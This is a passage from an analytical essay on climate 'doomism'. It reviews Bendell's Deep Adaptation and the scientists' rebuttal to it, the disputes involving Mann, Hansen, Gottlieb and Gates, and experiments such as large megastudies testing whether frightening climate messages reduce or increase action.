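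Allen (2023), in *Why 1.5° C Matters*, complained that people were describing the target as "on life support" or "in intensive care". Then 2024 became the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Scientists judge whether the world has passed the limit from an average over many years, so one hot year doesn't settle it, but the United Nations has since conceded that the world will pass it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, which warns people who put dates on advanced AI against the same mistake, describes climate campaigners explaining that they had not lost after all and adopting the message that "every fraction of a degree matters".

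That message was accurate long before 2024. Allen wrote in 2019 that every half a degree matters and that there was no boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons". But listeners who had heard for six years that 1.5°C was the edge of a cliff could easily see the new message as an excuse.

### Jem Bendell

Jem Bendell released *Deep Adaptation* on 27 July 2018, more than two months before the IPCC report behind the twelve-year slogan, so his belief that it was too late did not come from the slogan. Bendell was a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, with no training as a climate scientist. He spent a couple of months reading recent climate research and concluded that warming would soon cause society to collapse.

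Bendell had first sent the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal*, whose reviewers demanded major changes. One worried that presenting collapse as an "inevitable reality" would leave readers feeling helpless. Bendell (2018) told the editor that this attitude itself enabled denial, and published the paper through his university as the study "they thought you should not read". The reviewers also found the language unscholarly, wanted him to engage with existing research and doubted that his climate data supported his argument, all common reasons for journals to turn down papers.

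Bendell's paper *Deep Adaptation* was downloaded more than half a million times within a year. On 14 July 2020, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, three scientists who belonged to Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements, published a long rebuttal titled *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They accused Bendell of choosing extreme predictions and ignoring the research that contradicted them. Bendell replied to the rebuttal almost line by line.

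| Claim in dispute | Nicholas and colleagues | Bendell's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the Arctic's summer ice could add half as much again to the warming from carbon dioxide | That would be about 0.4°C. Research suggests 0.15°C to 0.2°C, of which about half has already happened | Admitted a mistake and corrected it, but expected ice-free summers to recur until no ice was left all year |
| The Arctic seabed could release a catastrophic amount of methane | Reviews find this unlikely this century. Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits emit 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, and fossil fuels about 100 million | Had called the reassuring research inconclusive, not the release certain. Replaced measurements taken from a blog with published studies |
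| Changes in the climate are non-linear and so may be uncontrollable | Non-linear does not mean unstoppable. Covid-19 spread exponentially until social distancing slowed it | Fair in theory, but changes as massive as rising seas probably are unstoppable |
| The IPCC underestimates the pace of change | Warming has stayed within the range that its models predicted | The models missed things that matter more, such as volatile weather |
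| Collapse could cause nuclear meltdowns and human extinction | This comes from Guy McPherson. Even a Chernobyl at every reactor would not kill everyone | Was describing what other people believed |
| Collapse is inevitable | The paper neither defines collapse nor explains how it would happen | Accepted both criticisms and recommended a book |

Bendell had the stronger argument about meltdowns. The passage came from a part of his paper about online groups that expect extinction, and he had described how their members disparage anyone who doubts it. He was less careful when he called a quotation from Nicholas and colleagues fake. They had quoted him as writing that there is no "effective" response. He objected that the quotation was not in the paper, but it was in his letter to the journal's editor, which he had appended to the paper.

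His last concession weakened his argument the most. In the letter he had called the climate science the core of the paper, from which everything else followed, but in his reply he said that his view also depended on how economies and governments work, which the paper had not explained. Even if he had been right about ice and methane, he would still have needed to show that the extra warming would bring down societies within decades.

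Thirteen days after the rebuttal, Bendell released a second edition of *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018). He now referred to "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" and stated that the paper "does not prove" it, but he kept his conclusion. He also defined collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of feeding, sheltering and protecting themselves and finding meaning. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, he later noted that Nicholas had been affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority and argued that the nuclear industry benefits from playing down alarming climate science. Even if that were Nicholas's motive, it would not change how much warming the loss of Arctic ice would cause.

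### Despair and Extinction Rebellion

Nicholas and colleagues also argued that Bendell's paper was bad for the climate movement. They wrote that if collapse were certain, it would make no sense to practise civil disobedience against governments about to fall apart. They cited a survey in which people who thought climate change was unstoppable did less about it.

Yet Nicholas and colleagues reported that parts of Extinction Rebellion had come to see Bendell's paper as "an integral part of our motivation". Bendell wrote a chapter for the movement's handbook and spoke at the launch of its protests in April 2019. PESA Agora's *Against deep adaptation (for geo-communism) in critiquing Jem Bendell* (2020) discusses one of the movement's mottos, "Hope dies, Action begins". Nicholas and colleagues suggested that some readers found the paper a relief because it explained why so little was being done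 about so great a danger. They were trying to show that the paper demotivates people, so they had no reason to invent this.

Bendell asked why, if expecting collapse makes people passive, so many who expect it take part in civil disobedience. He suggested that having nothing to lose gives them power. He also pointed out that Marx's prediction that capitalism would collapse did not make Marx's followers apathetic. But they expected something better to replace it, and readers of *Deep Adaptation* have less to look forward to.

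None of this shows how common either reaction was. People already inclined to protest may have been more likely to read Bendell, and nobody counted the readers who gave up quietly. But the cases do show that people can despair and still be active. Gerard Mazza was a full-time environmental activist when he came to believe that humanity was more or less doomed. In *Coming Back from Climate Doomism*, he describes how Bendell's ideas added to his panic and disillusionment.

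It may matter whether people present collapse as a prediction or as a warning. In *Climate futures*, Finnerty, Piazza and Levine (2025) analysed how 27 environmentally concerned scientists from 11 countries talked about the future. Some described collapse as beyond human control. Others described it as something people could still avert, and suggested a much wider range of remedies, from collective action to new technology. The study covers how scientists argue and does not show what their listeners do.

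### Jonathan Franzen

The novelist Jonathan Franzen reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In his 2019 *New Yorker* essay, *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, he accepted that people could technically avoid a climate apocalypse but thought they would not. Mazza quotes him describing his "own kind of modelling", in which he imagined ten thousand future scenarios, applying the limits of psychology and politics, and the world warmed by at least two degrees in all of them.

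Mazza replies that politics can change quickly. The Australian Capital Territory has run on renewable electricity since 2019, and the owners of Australia's dirtiest coal power station decided to close it thirteen years early. These examples are encouraging but small. Under current policies, warming is still projected to reach nearly three degrees by 2100, so Franzen's forecast about two degrees looks reasonable.

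Franzen's conclusion doesn't follow from it. He still favoured cutting emissions, partly to buy time, but he treated two degrees as a point of no return. Here the thinking behind deadlines does lead to "too late", because someone who believes disaster begins at a particular temperature, and sees that the world will pass it, has little reason to care how far past it the world goes.

### What emissions still decide

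Allen, Babiker and colleagues found that emissions up to 2018 were unlikely to cause more than another half a degree of warming over the following two or three decades, or over a century. Many people assume that past emissions have already locked in much more than that. If the world brought net carbon dioxide emissions to zero and kept them there, while reducing the warming effect of other pollutants, human-caused warming would stop for at least several decades.

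Warming roughly stops at net zero carbon dioxide emissions because two slow processes nearly cancel out. The oceans are still warming in response to the carbon dioxide already in the air, which by itself would push temperatures up. But oceans and plants also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which weakens the heating. The peak temperature therefore depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide people emit before they reach net zero. pv Europe reports that the IPCC repeated this point in 2022, and that it put net zero in the early 2050s to limit warming to 1.5°C and in the early 2070s to limit it to 2°C.

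In 2018 the planet was warming by about 0.2°C per decade, so each year of delay added roughly 0.02°C. No single year decides the outcome, and action still makes a difference however late it starts.

Damage rises with temperature too. The IPCC report projected that 6% of insect species would lose more than half of their range at 1.5°C of warming, and 18% would at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would be free of ice in about one summer per century at 1.5°C, and in at least one per decade at 2°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C could spare up to several hundred million people by 2050 from being both poor and exposed to climate risks. Damage would keep rising above 2°C, so Franzen's forecast, even if correct, is no reason to settle for partial efforts to limit warming.

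Even if warming stopped, the seas would keep rising, and temperatures would stay high for centuries unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air. Some losses would be nearly complete at temperatures the world is likely to reach. The report expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. It may well be too late for most reefs, and people who depend on them for food or income can say so without being doomists about the climate as a whole.

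## Does the charge of doomism protect climate action or shut down debate?

Jem Bendell and Jonathan Franzen believed what they told readers, that it was too late, but Michael Mann argues that polluters help to spread the same message because they profit from it. In his 2021 book *The New Climate War*, he wrote that "doomism today arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial". *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* (2022) quotes this line and lists other common complaints about climate pessimists, such as that they pick the worst figures from the research, or that they are privileged white men from the West. Mann's complaint is political. He told an audience in 2024 that "bad actors" fan doomism because it pushes likely campaigners "to the sidelines, which is where polluters and petrostates want them", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can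 be stopped, top climate scientist says*.

An oil company gains little by discouraging someone who thinks global warming is a hoax, since he would not have campaigned anyway. A student who accepts the science might campaign, and denial won't put her off. If she decides the cause is hopeless, the company loses an opponent without having to dispute the science. Mann and Hotez add that polluters also benefit when doomers attack climate scientists, because the quarrel divides people who ought to be allies. This argument holds only if polluters are spreading despair and despair is making people give up.

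### Do polluters spread despair?

In Live Science's extract from *Science Under Siege* (2025), Mann and Hotez offer tweets as evidence. Eliot Jacobson, the self-described doomer, had about 75,000 followers when he wrote that he loathed Mann and Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist, and called them "hopium addicts". "Hopium", from "hope" and "opium", is slang for comforting but false hope. The tweets show that some doomers despise Mann, but they don't connect Jacobson or anyone else with an oil company. Mann and Hotez write that bots and trolls have "carefully nurtured" the quarrel, but the extract identifies no fake accounts or payments. It also gives an explanation that doesn't require polluters, which is that extreme claims go viral and people can make money from the followers they attract.

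Polluters stand to gain from despair about climate change. That is a good reason to investigate whether they spread it, but it isn't evidence that they do.

A 2024 opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that if doomers really helped the oil industry, the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes climate science, would be publishing Jacobson and Guy McPherson. It says the industry advertises optimism instead, and cites a cheerful Chevron commercial. One commercial is thin evidence too, and a company that wanted to spread despair would probably use anonymous accounts. But if the alleged campaign is secret, Mann has even more need of documents or data to show that it exists.

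*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists doomism as one of twelve arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. The ten social scientists began with the arguments they knew of, then refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries. They sorted the twelve by the question to which each argument is a negative answer.

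| Question | Argument for delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Others should go first | The British politician Nigel Farage pointed out that his country emits only 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Do we need transformative changes? | Modest measures or future inventions will do | A British minister, Matt Hancock, had heard that electric planes were "on the horizon" |
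| Is acting worth the cost? | The cure is worse than the disease | A Massachusetts petroleum lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| Is it still possible? | People can't change, or it is too late | Franzen's *New Yorker* essay |

Lamb and colleagues call the last group "surrender". It contains doomism and a related argument, "change is impossible", which holds that politics or human nature will defeat any strong policy. Many of the quotations for the other three groups come from politicians, lobbyists and an oil producers' organisation, while the two under surrender come from opinion articles in *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*. This pattern does not support Mann's argument, but it is weak evidence because Lamb and colleagues chose the quotations to illustrate the arguments, not to measure who uses them. They also accept that people may make any of the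 twelve arguments in good faith.

### Does despair sideline people?

Lamb and colleagues wrote that doomist statements "can result in a paralysing state of shock and resignation". Their only evidence of paralysis was a 2019 editorial by the geographer Mike Hulme. They say in their conclusion that their analysis does not show how the twelve arguments affect climate politics, how often people use them or who uses them. The paper classifies arguments, so it can't be cited as proof that doomism delays action.

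In *Why climate despair is a luxury*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2023) gives a more developed account of how despair might do harm. She distinguishes a warning ("You could be annihilated"), which leaves room to act, from a prophecy ("You will be annihilated"), which she thinks partly fulfils itself by discouraging the people who might have prevented the outcome. She also objects to confident optimism, because someone who is sure that all will be well has as little reason to act as someone who is sure that all is lost.

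Solnit's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada to the United States. "Armchair experts" told campaigners that they could never stop it, but it was blocked in early 2021. Their error is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of defeat. But because the campaigners won anyway, the example does not show that defeatists discouraged anyone from taking part. Solnit, an experienced activist, believes that they did and that every such campaign would be easier without them, but she gives no count of the people who stayed away.

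Solnit also gives a moral argument that doesn't depend on numbers. Giving up makes life easier for people in safe, rich countries, but it would endanger people facing floods, and many of them haven't given up. The Pacific Climate Warriors, who campaign in 15 threatened island nations, use the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting." Solnit says that when comfortable people declare such places lost, they surrender on behalf of others who never asked them to. This objection is strong against people who despair in public and then do nothing, but weaker against those who despair and keep campaigning. Solnit accepts that many people go on resisting on principle even when despair is realistic.

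The sociologist Diana Stuart makes the broadest claims about doomism's harm. In *I have no future* (2025), she argues that it undermines action, damages mental health and makes social change less likely. She offers four replies: that it rests on a misunderstanding of the science, that limiting warming can still save a great deal, that people underestimate how many others support climate action, and that the crisis could lead to a fairer society. Her 2026 book describes people who can't imagine the necessary changes and so "look away and do nothing".

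Her point about public support is the most practical of the four. A woman who thinks a carbon tax would work, but wrongly believes that most of her neighbours oppose it, may give up for a reason unrelated to physics. Solnit reports that most Americans make this mistake and think support for climate action is far lower than it is. An opinion poll could correct that kind of hopelessness without anyone playing down the danger.

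### Who gets accused?

In *Hope vs Hopium*, Nick Gottlieb of Simon Fraser University argues that the campaign against doomism does more harm than doomism itself. He writes that the psychology is far from settled and that there is little evidence that doomers are a serious political obstacle. He thinks the accusation serves to protect capitalism. Someone who doubts that a capitalist economy can stop global warming sounds pessimistic, so critics can call him a doomer instead of answering his argument.

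Gottlieb also objects to the insistence on hope. He argues that writers who must follow each piece of bad news with a reassuring one about solar panels may persuade readers that the transition to clean energy will happen by itself. He thinks journalists and scientists who soften their findings to avoid frightening people are treating the public like children, and he fears that voters who notice will turn to the far right. Gottlieb has not tested these predictions, just as Mann has not measured the effect of despair. Both men also ask who gains, Mann from doomism and Gottlieb from the charge of doomism, and treat the answer as a sign of what is going on.

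Gottlieb has better support for the claim that critics use the label carelessly. *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* examines Mann's treatment of the American writer Roy Scranton. Mann called Scranton "the ultimate doomist" and said that he had "literally" written a book titled *We're Doomed*. The full title is *We're Doomed. Now What?* Mann also condemned one of Scranton's tweets as an attack on young climate activists, but Scranton was mainly criticizing how older people in power portrayed the young and left the problem to them. In an essay in the book Mann cited, Scranton calls it "ethically inexcusable" to unload responsibility for the world onto the future.

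Scranton is still a doomist by most definitions. In *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* (2015), he wrote that "this civilization is already dead", and he has little faith in protest because he thinks marchers have no control over the energy supply. But he also asks how people should live once they accept that their civilization is dead, and Mann's account of him omits that question.

Stuart's views don't fit the theory that the charge of doomism protects capitalism. She wants both to stamp out doomism and to change the economy profoundly. *A Climate Agenda for System Change* (2023), which she wrote with colleagues, criticises "techno-capitalist strategies" and discusses what might replace them. *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* notes that dislike of pessimists is one of the few things that supporters of market solutions and opponents of capitalism share. So the charge can't simply be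 a defence of the present economy, though some people may use it as one.

Calls for deep change can also delay climate action. The psychologist Paul Stern argued in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (2020) that Lamb and colleagues had left out some ways their own side could cause delay, such as rejecting small steps because they fall short of a transformation. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide this year does more good than avoiding one in twenty years, and small steps are easier to take soon. They may lead to large ones, as the gradual spread of rooftop solar has begun to change whole energy systems. Stern also counted scorn for emissions targets and a heavy emphasis on adaptation as forms of delay.

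With Stern's additions, however, the list of delaying arguments covers both people who want too little change and people who will accept nothing less than a lot, which includes most participants in a debate about climate policy. This matters because Lamb and colleagues hoped their list would help with inoculation, which means warning people about a manipulative technique, with a mild example, so that they recognise it later. Inoculation makes sense against a forged graph, but "Governments will probably not act in time" may be a sincere forecast and may be correct. People who have learned to hear it as a trick will be less likely to ask whether it is true.

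### James Hansen and "hopium"

Mann's dispute with James Hansen shows the charge of doomism being used against a scientist who has not given up. Mann and Hotez praise the predictions Hansen made about global warming decades ago, but now count him among the "soft doomists". In *"A Miracle Will Occur" Is Not Sensible Climate Policy*, Hansen, Kharecha and Sato (2023) declared even the 2°C goal dead if governments rely only on emissions cuts and plausible amounts of carbon removal.

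Hansen returned the insult in *Global Warming Acceleration* (Hansen, Sato and Kharecha, 2024), applying "hopium" to government policy. He dismisses promises of net zero by mid-century as wishful thinking because he sees no workable plan for supplying enough clean power. Jacobson had used the word to mock scientists for saying that people can still act, but Hansen uses it while calling for a fee on carbon with the money returned to the public, more nuclear power and research into how close the ice sheets are to collapse. He writes that a bright future for today's young people is still possible. He also complains that careless talk of "tipping points" encourages fatalism, much as Mann says doomers do.

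Some of the disagreement is about physics. Hansen and colleagues calculate that the planet warmed by 0.30°C per decade from 2010 to 2023, compared with 0.18°C per decade over the previous forty years. They attribute the faster warming to cleaner air. Sulphur pollution from ships forms particles that reflect sunlight, partly by brightening clouds, and new rules on shipping fuel have removed most of this pollution. Hansen's team estimates that the reduction has added at least 0.5 watts of heating per square metre, several times another published estimate of 0.079 watts. The team also thinks that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 4.8°C, whereas many models give about 3°C.

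These differences are large, but the forecasts that follow from them are closer together. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2024) extended their graph to 2050 and found Hansen's projected warming "basically indistinguishable" from the average of a screened set of mainstream models. They wrote that everyone should expect warming to speed up unless emissions fall sharply, and that the disagreement is over whether anyone can detect the acceleration yet.

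The rest of the disagreement is about what governments will do. Mann and Hotez wrote in 2025 that the world could still stay below 1.5°C if it cut emissions rapidly within the decade, and they accused Hansen of confusing his pessimism about politics with physics. They were right to separate what the world can't do from what it won't do, and Hansen blurred the two when he tweeted that the United Nations was lying because it knew the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were dead. But he was right about 1.5°C, as the United Nations has since conceded, and a government deciding in 2023 how high to build its sea walls would have done better to believe Hansen than to rely on what was still physically possible.

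Mann and Hotez also object to Hansen's interest in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. They argue that this could have unpredictable side effects, and that the prospect of a technological remedy gives people an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Both objections deserve an answer from Hansen, and neither depends on calling him a doomist.

Hansen's case is also a problem for Gottlieb's argument. Hansen's carbon fee is a market measure that many economists support, so Mann can't be calling him a soft doomist to protect capitalism. The label hasn't silenced him either, since he still publishes and other climate scientists check his numbers in public. He complains that the dominance of climate models allows "censorship of alternative perspectives", but this complaint is about how scientists judge research, and he was making it well before Mann called him a doomist.

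### The case for pessimism

Some writers defend climate pessimism itself, not only people wrongly accused of it. One defence is that a climate forecast is partly a forecast of politics. Franzen listed three conditions for staying within two degrees: drastic energy conservation worldwide, the right government policies, and huge numbers of people willing to give up their way of life. He thought human nature made this impossible. *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* finds him too sure of himself, because he leaves out altruism and cooperation and can't really have imagined ten thousand futures. But it agrees that even when computer models show a pathway is technically feasible, someone still has to judge whether voters will accept it.

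Doomism can also be defended as honest. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025, and *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* asks whether preaching a hope that depends on an implausible target is much different from preaching doom. Campaigners who know that a target is out of reach but keep quiet to protect morale are relying on their supporters not finding out. The philosopher Clive Hamilton goes further and considers despair a reasonable response to the facts, though one that people can move through to acceptance and then ethical action.

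The Common Dreams writer makes the boldest claim, that despair produces the best fighters. The Jews of the Warsaw Ghetto rose against the Nazis when they had no hope left, and the writer suggests that Nat Turner and John Brown, who led revolts against American slavery, may have been doomers too. These examples are a poor guide to how most people who read about the climate will react. The fighters in Warsaw expected to die whether they fought or not, so they had little to lose by fighting. A comfortable person who despairs of the climate can go back to work and book a holiday. Solnit's point about luxury explains why hopelessness might lead some people to revolt and others to carry on as before.

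### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

In October 2025, people who had spent years arguing against doomism faced a similar charge themselves. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of clean energy, published *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), a memo addressed to the coming United Nations climate conference in Brazil. He called climate change serious but rejected the "doomsday view" that it would "decimate civilization" (Worland, 2025). Gates wanted governments to keep backing clean technology, protect spending on health and development, and judge climate policy by how much it improves people's lives. He also claimed that the doomsday view makes policymakers focus too much on near-term emissions goals (Smith, 2025).

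Gates was accusing people of alarmism. A fatalist would have no interest in near-term emissions goals, so he must have been criticising people who still thought cutting emissions quickly was worthwhile. Quartz nevertheless reported that he had warned against an outlook that "concedes little can be done". By then "doomsday" could mean either caring too much about cutting emissions or no longer caring, and a reader of the headlines could not tell which.

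Within days, Mann (2025), in *Michael Mann to Bill Gates*, complained about the memo's timing, just before the conference, and accused Gates of thinking that every problem has a "technofix", the word Mann and Hotez had also used for Hansen's plans to cool the planet. Three weeks later, Mann (2025), in *Bill Gates's climate comments are a distraction*, made the familiar point that every fraction of a degree matters and added, "That's the agency we hold." The argument works against doomers as well as Gates, since doomers deny that people can prevent more warming and Gates thought governments were trying too hard to do so in the short term.

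Other scientists were angry too. E&E News' *Scientists fume over Bill Gates climate memo* reports their fear that one of the world's richest men was sending the wrong message to the negotiators. Yet Gates's statement that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise" is close to what Mann tells doomers who predict extinction. Gates and his critics disagreed about how much damage short of extinction to expect, and about whether governments would do more good by spending money on vaccines instead of on cutting emissions now. Neither side could settle those questions by accusing the other of doomism.

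Gates's defenders borrowed arguments from the campaign against doomism. In *Bill Gates got climate communication right*, Abramson (2025) wrote that fear-based messages, "however accurate", had reached the limits of their effectiveness. Mann had made much the same argument against David Wallace-Wells in 2017. Lamb and colleagues had cited an editorial by Hulme when discussing the paralysing effect of doomism. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* (2025), Hulme restated Gates's points approvingly, calling climate change a real risk but not an existential one, and global temperature a poor target for policy. Mann and Hulme both dislike apocalyptic language, but Mann wants people to cut emissions with more confidence, while Hulme wants them to worry less about the temperature.

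The label was soon applied to Mann's own research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. His colleague Joe Romm wrote that global warming could well decimate civilisation, and that Gates's advice would make this more likely. In *Joe Romm*, a post on a free-market energy blog, Bradley (2025) said that "doomism is alive and well" at the centre despite Mann's advice to the contrary. But Romm was arguing that the choice of policy would change the outcome, which a doomist denies. Bradley took Romm's severe warning as a sign of surrender, as Mann had done with Hansen's.

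### What each side would have to show

Supporting Mann's claim about polluters would take company records, payments or social media data showing that fossil-fuel interests promote the message that it is too late, not just that they welcome it. To support the claim that doomism stops people from taking part, researchers would have to follow people who see the message and compare them with similar people who don't, because someone who has already dropped out of a campaign may adopt despair afterwards as an excuse. Experiments and surveys have tested parts of this claim. Mann's comparison of doomism with denial also requires an estimate of how much action each prevents, and denial has had the support of governments.

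Gottlieb would have to show that critics call people doomers because of the changes those people want. A fair test would compare two equally gloomy writers, one who wants a carbon tax and one who wants to end capitalism. If critics called only the second a doomer, and editors or funders then dropped her, Gottlieb would have good evidence that the label shuts down debate. He would also need to show that hopeful coverage makes readers less willing to support radical policies, since Stuart expects it to make them more willing.

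## Do frightening climate messages make people act less?

When Michael Mann and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that fear "does not motivate", a little research supported them. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked small groups of people in Britain about images of climate change. Frightening images caught their attention and made the subject seem important, but tended to leave them feeling unable to do anything about it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages increased scepticism about global warming among people who believed most firmly that the world is just. A version that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect. Both studies were small, and neither tracked what people did afterwards.

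Research on frightening messages in general suggested the opposite. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies, mostly about health, of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly in the intended direction. Messages that also told people how to protect themselves worked better, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Warnings about a threat that no individual can remove may work differently. Since 2024, several large experiments have tested climate messages directly.

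### A doom message in 63 countries

The largest of these experiments is an intervention tournament, or megastudy, which compares many messages or exercises on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had proposed all eleven in the hope that they would help. One was a pie chart showing that 99% of climate scientists agree about global warming, and another asked people to write a letter for a small child to read in 2055. The study randomly assigned participants to an intervention or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

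One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" text, in which people read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". That phrase and much of the surrounding passage come, with small changes, from the opening of David Wallace-Wells's 2017 magazine story, so the experiment is close to a test of how that story affected its readers.

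The message was frightening but not doomist. The passages that Vlasceanu and colleagues print describe terrors as possible and do not claim that it is too late to prevent them. People might react differently if they were told that nothing can be done.

After the messages, the researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share a post about the climate, and effort on a task that paid for trees. On average, none of the eleven messages reduced belief or support for policies, and even the best raised them by less than three points out of 100. The doom message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other message did.

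The doom message made people more willing to share a post that described a remedy rather than a threat. The post explained that leaving meat and dairy out of two meals in three could cut the emissions from a person's food by 60%. But agreeing to share a post takes almost no effort. It may also depend on local habits as much as on concern, since willingness to share ranged from about 18% in Latvia to 93% in Kenya, while belief in climate change was high almost everywhere.

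Vlasceanu and colleagues also tested whether people would put in effort to have trees planted. On each page of the task, participants searched 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. Each page they finished paid for a real tree, up to a limit of eight, and they could stop at any time. About half completed all eight pages. None of the messages led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and four, including the doom message, appeared to reduce the number.

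### Despair or lack of time?

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fall in tree planting. One is demobilisation, in which people who had just read about an enormous problem may have felt that planting a few trees was futile. The other is the time the study took, which fits the results better because the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. Participants had signed up for a study that they expected to take 15 minutes, and the trees came after the other three measures. Some of the exercises took several minutes, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds reading Dickens.

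Two of those four were not meant to frighten anyone. One was the letter to a child, in which people described what they had done for the planet. The other was a flier about working together to cut emissions, followed by 15 questions. Neither seems likely to make people despair, but writing a hundred words could plausibly leave someone less keen to search for numbers.

In every group, people who were willing to share the post planted more trees than those who were not, so people also did not seem to use easy actions as an excuse to skip the hard one.

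The researchers tried to separate despair from lack of time by adjusting statistically for how long people had spent on each exercise. After the adjustment, five messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the doom message was not one of them. Some messages still appeared to reduce tree planting. The article does not name them, so it is unclear whether they included the doom message.

The adjustment also has a weakness. People chose how long to spend on the exercise, and conscientious people may both read more slowly and plant more trees. The adjustment would then underestimate how much a long exercise reduces planting, and would attribute to the message some of the reduction that came from people running out of time.

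The evidence of harm is stronger among people who doubted climate change. The doom message reduced support for climate policies among those whose belief was low or middling, up to about 65 on a scale of 100. This finding is less certain because the researchers did not measure belief before the message and had to estimate it from later answers, but it resembles Feinberg and Willer's earlier result. Oddly, the message also made sceptics more willing to share the post.

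This result matters to campaigners trying to win sceptics over to a carbon tax, but it gives little support to Mann's argument about doomism, which concerns people who already accept the science. Average belief in this experiment was about 86 out of 100, and the people whose support fell were well below that.

Experts were poor at predicting how the messages would affect people. In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American participants' responses. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Confident claims about what a frightening article will make people do, including those made in 2017, therefore deserve some suspicion if they are made without data.

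### The same message with time held constant

For *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues gave some of the same participants another task, in which helping took no extra time. They analysed results from 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. These people had already received one of the messages and had the chance to plant trees.

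Each person began by clicking as many boxes as possible in ten seconds, which set a personal maximum. Then, in each of 24 rounds, they chose whether to rest or click for ten seconds. Resting earned 3 credits for a charity, while clicking at 50% to 95% of their maximum earned up to 20. The credits became real donations. In half of the rounds the charity worked to reduce carbon emissions, and in the other half it provided food to prevent starvation.

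People in the control group were slightly more willing to work for the food charity than for the climate charity, but those who had read the doom message showed no such preference. Their choices were shifted towards the climate charity by about 3 percentage points compared with the control group. If the message had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). So the doom message, which had seemed to discourage tree planting, seemed to encourage effort when working and resting took equally long.

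The evidence that it encouraged effort is fairly weak. Cutler and colleagues compared eleven messages with the control group and tested each at the usual 5% significance level. If none of the messages worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would pass. Four passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but all the comparisons used the same control group of 283 people. If that group was unusually fond of the food charity, every message would look more effective than it was.

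The measure is also relative, so it would rise if people worked less for the hungry and no harder for the climate. The researchers used a mathematical model to produce a second measure, which estimated how steeply effort reduced the value each person placed on a donation. The doom message had no clear effect on it. Two other messages did well on both measures. One presented climate change as a danger close to home, and the other as a threat to the national way of life.

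The study is more useful as a check on the tree-planting result. Among these participants, the effects on tree planting disappeared once Cutler and colleagues accounted for time, and 61% had planted all eight trees, so the task could not measure any extra enthusiasm they had. The number of pages people finished was also about as closely related to their effort for the food charity as to their effort for the climate, which suggests that the tree task partly measures patience with tedious jobs.

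The studies are also harder to compare because Cutler and colleagues excluded nearly half of the eligible people who reached the clicking task, for misunderstanding the instructions or missing too many rounds. They found signs that whether inattentive people were included may help explain why the two tasks gave different results. Frightening messages might affect attentive and inattentive readers differently, but the fall in tree planting is still poor evidence that fear led to despair.

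### Imagining a disaster that people could prevent

Mann himself helped run an experiment in which fear and plans to act rose together. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did none. In four of the exercises, people imagined and wrote about a scene from either a bad future that could follow from failing to deal with climate change or a good one that could follow from action. The person living in that future was either the participant or a fictional character.

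Everyone then reported whether they intended to do more or less of twelve actions, such as driving less, eating vegan meals, donating and volunteering. They also rated how much each action would help if many people did it, which the researchers call perceived impact.

People who imagined themselves in the bad future showed the largest rise in intentions to act of any group. They also reported more fear, more anger and a greater sense of risk. The letter to a child had the second-largest effect, only slightly smaller, and also raised anger, hope and determination. Both exercises increased intentions to take part in collective action, such as volunteering, and to change personal habits.

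Six exercises clearly raised intentions. They included both versions of the bad future and neither version of the good one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hope motivated people and fear didn't. But it doesn't prove that imagining a bad future works better than imagining a good one, because Sinclair and colleagues compared each exercise only with the control group.

Mann could fairly reply that the experiment did not test his case against doomism. He objects to messages that make the problem look unsolvable, whereas the participants imagined a disaster that people could still prevent. The experiment does count against the broader claim that fear fails to motivate people.

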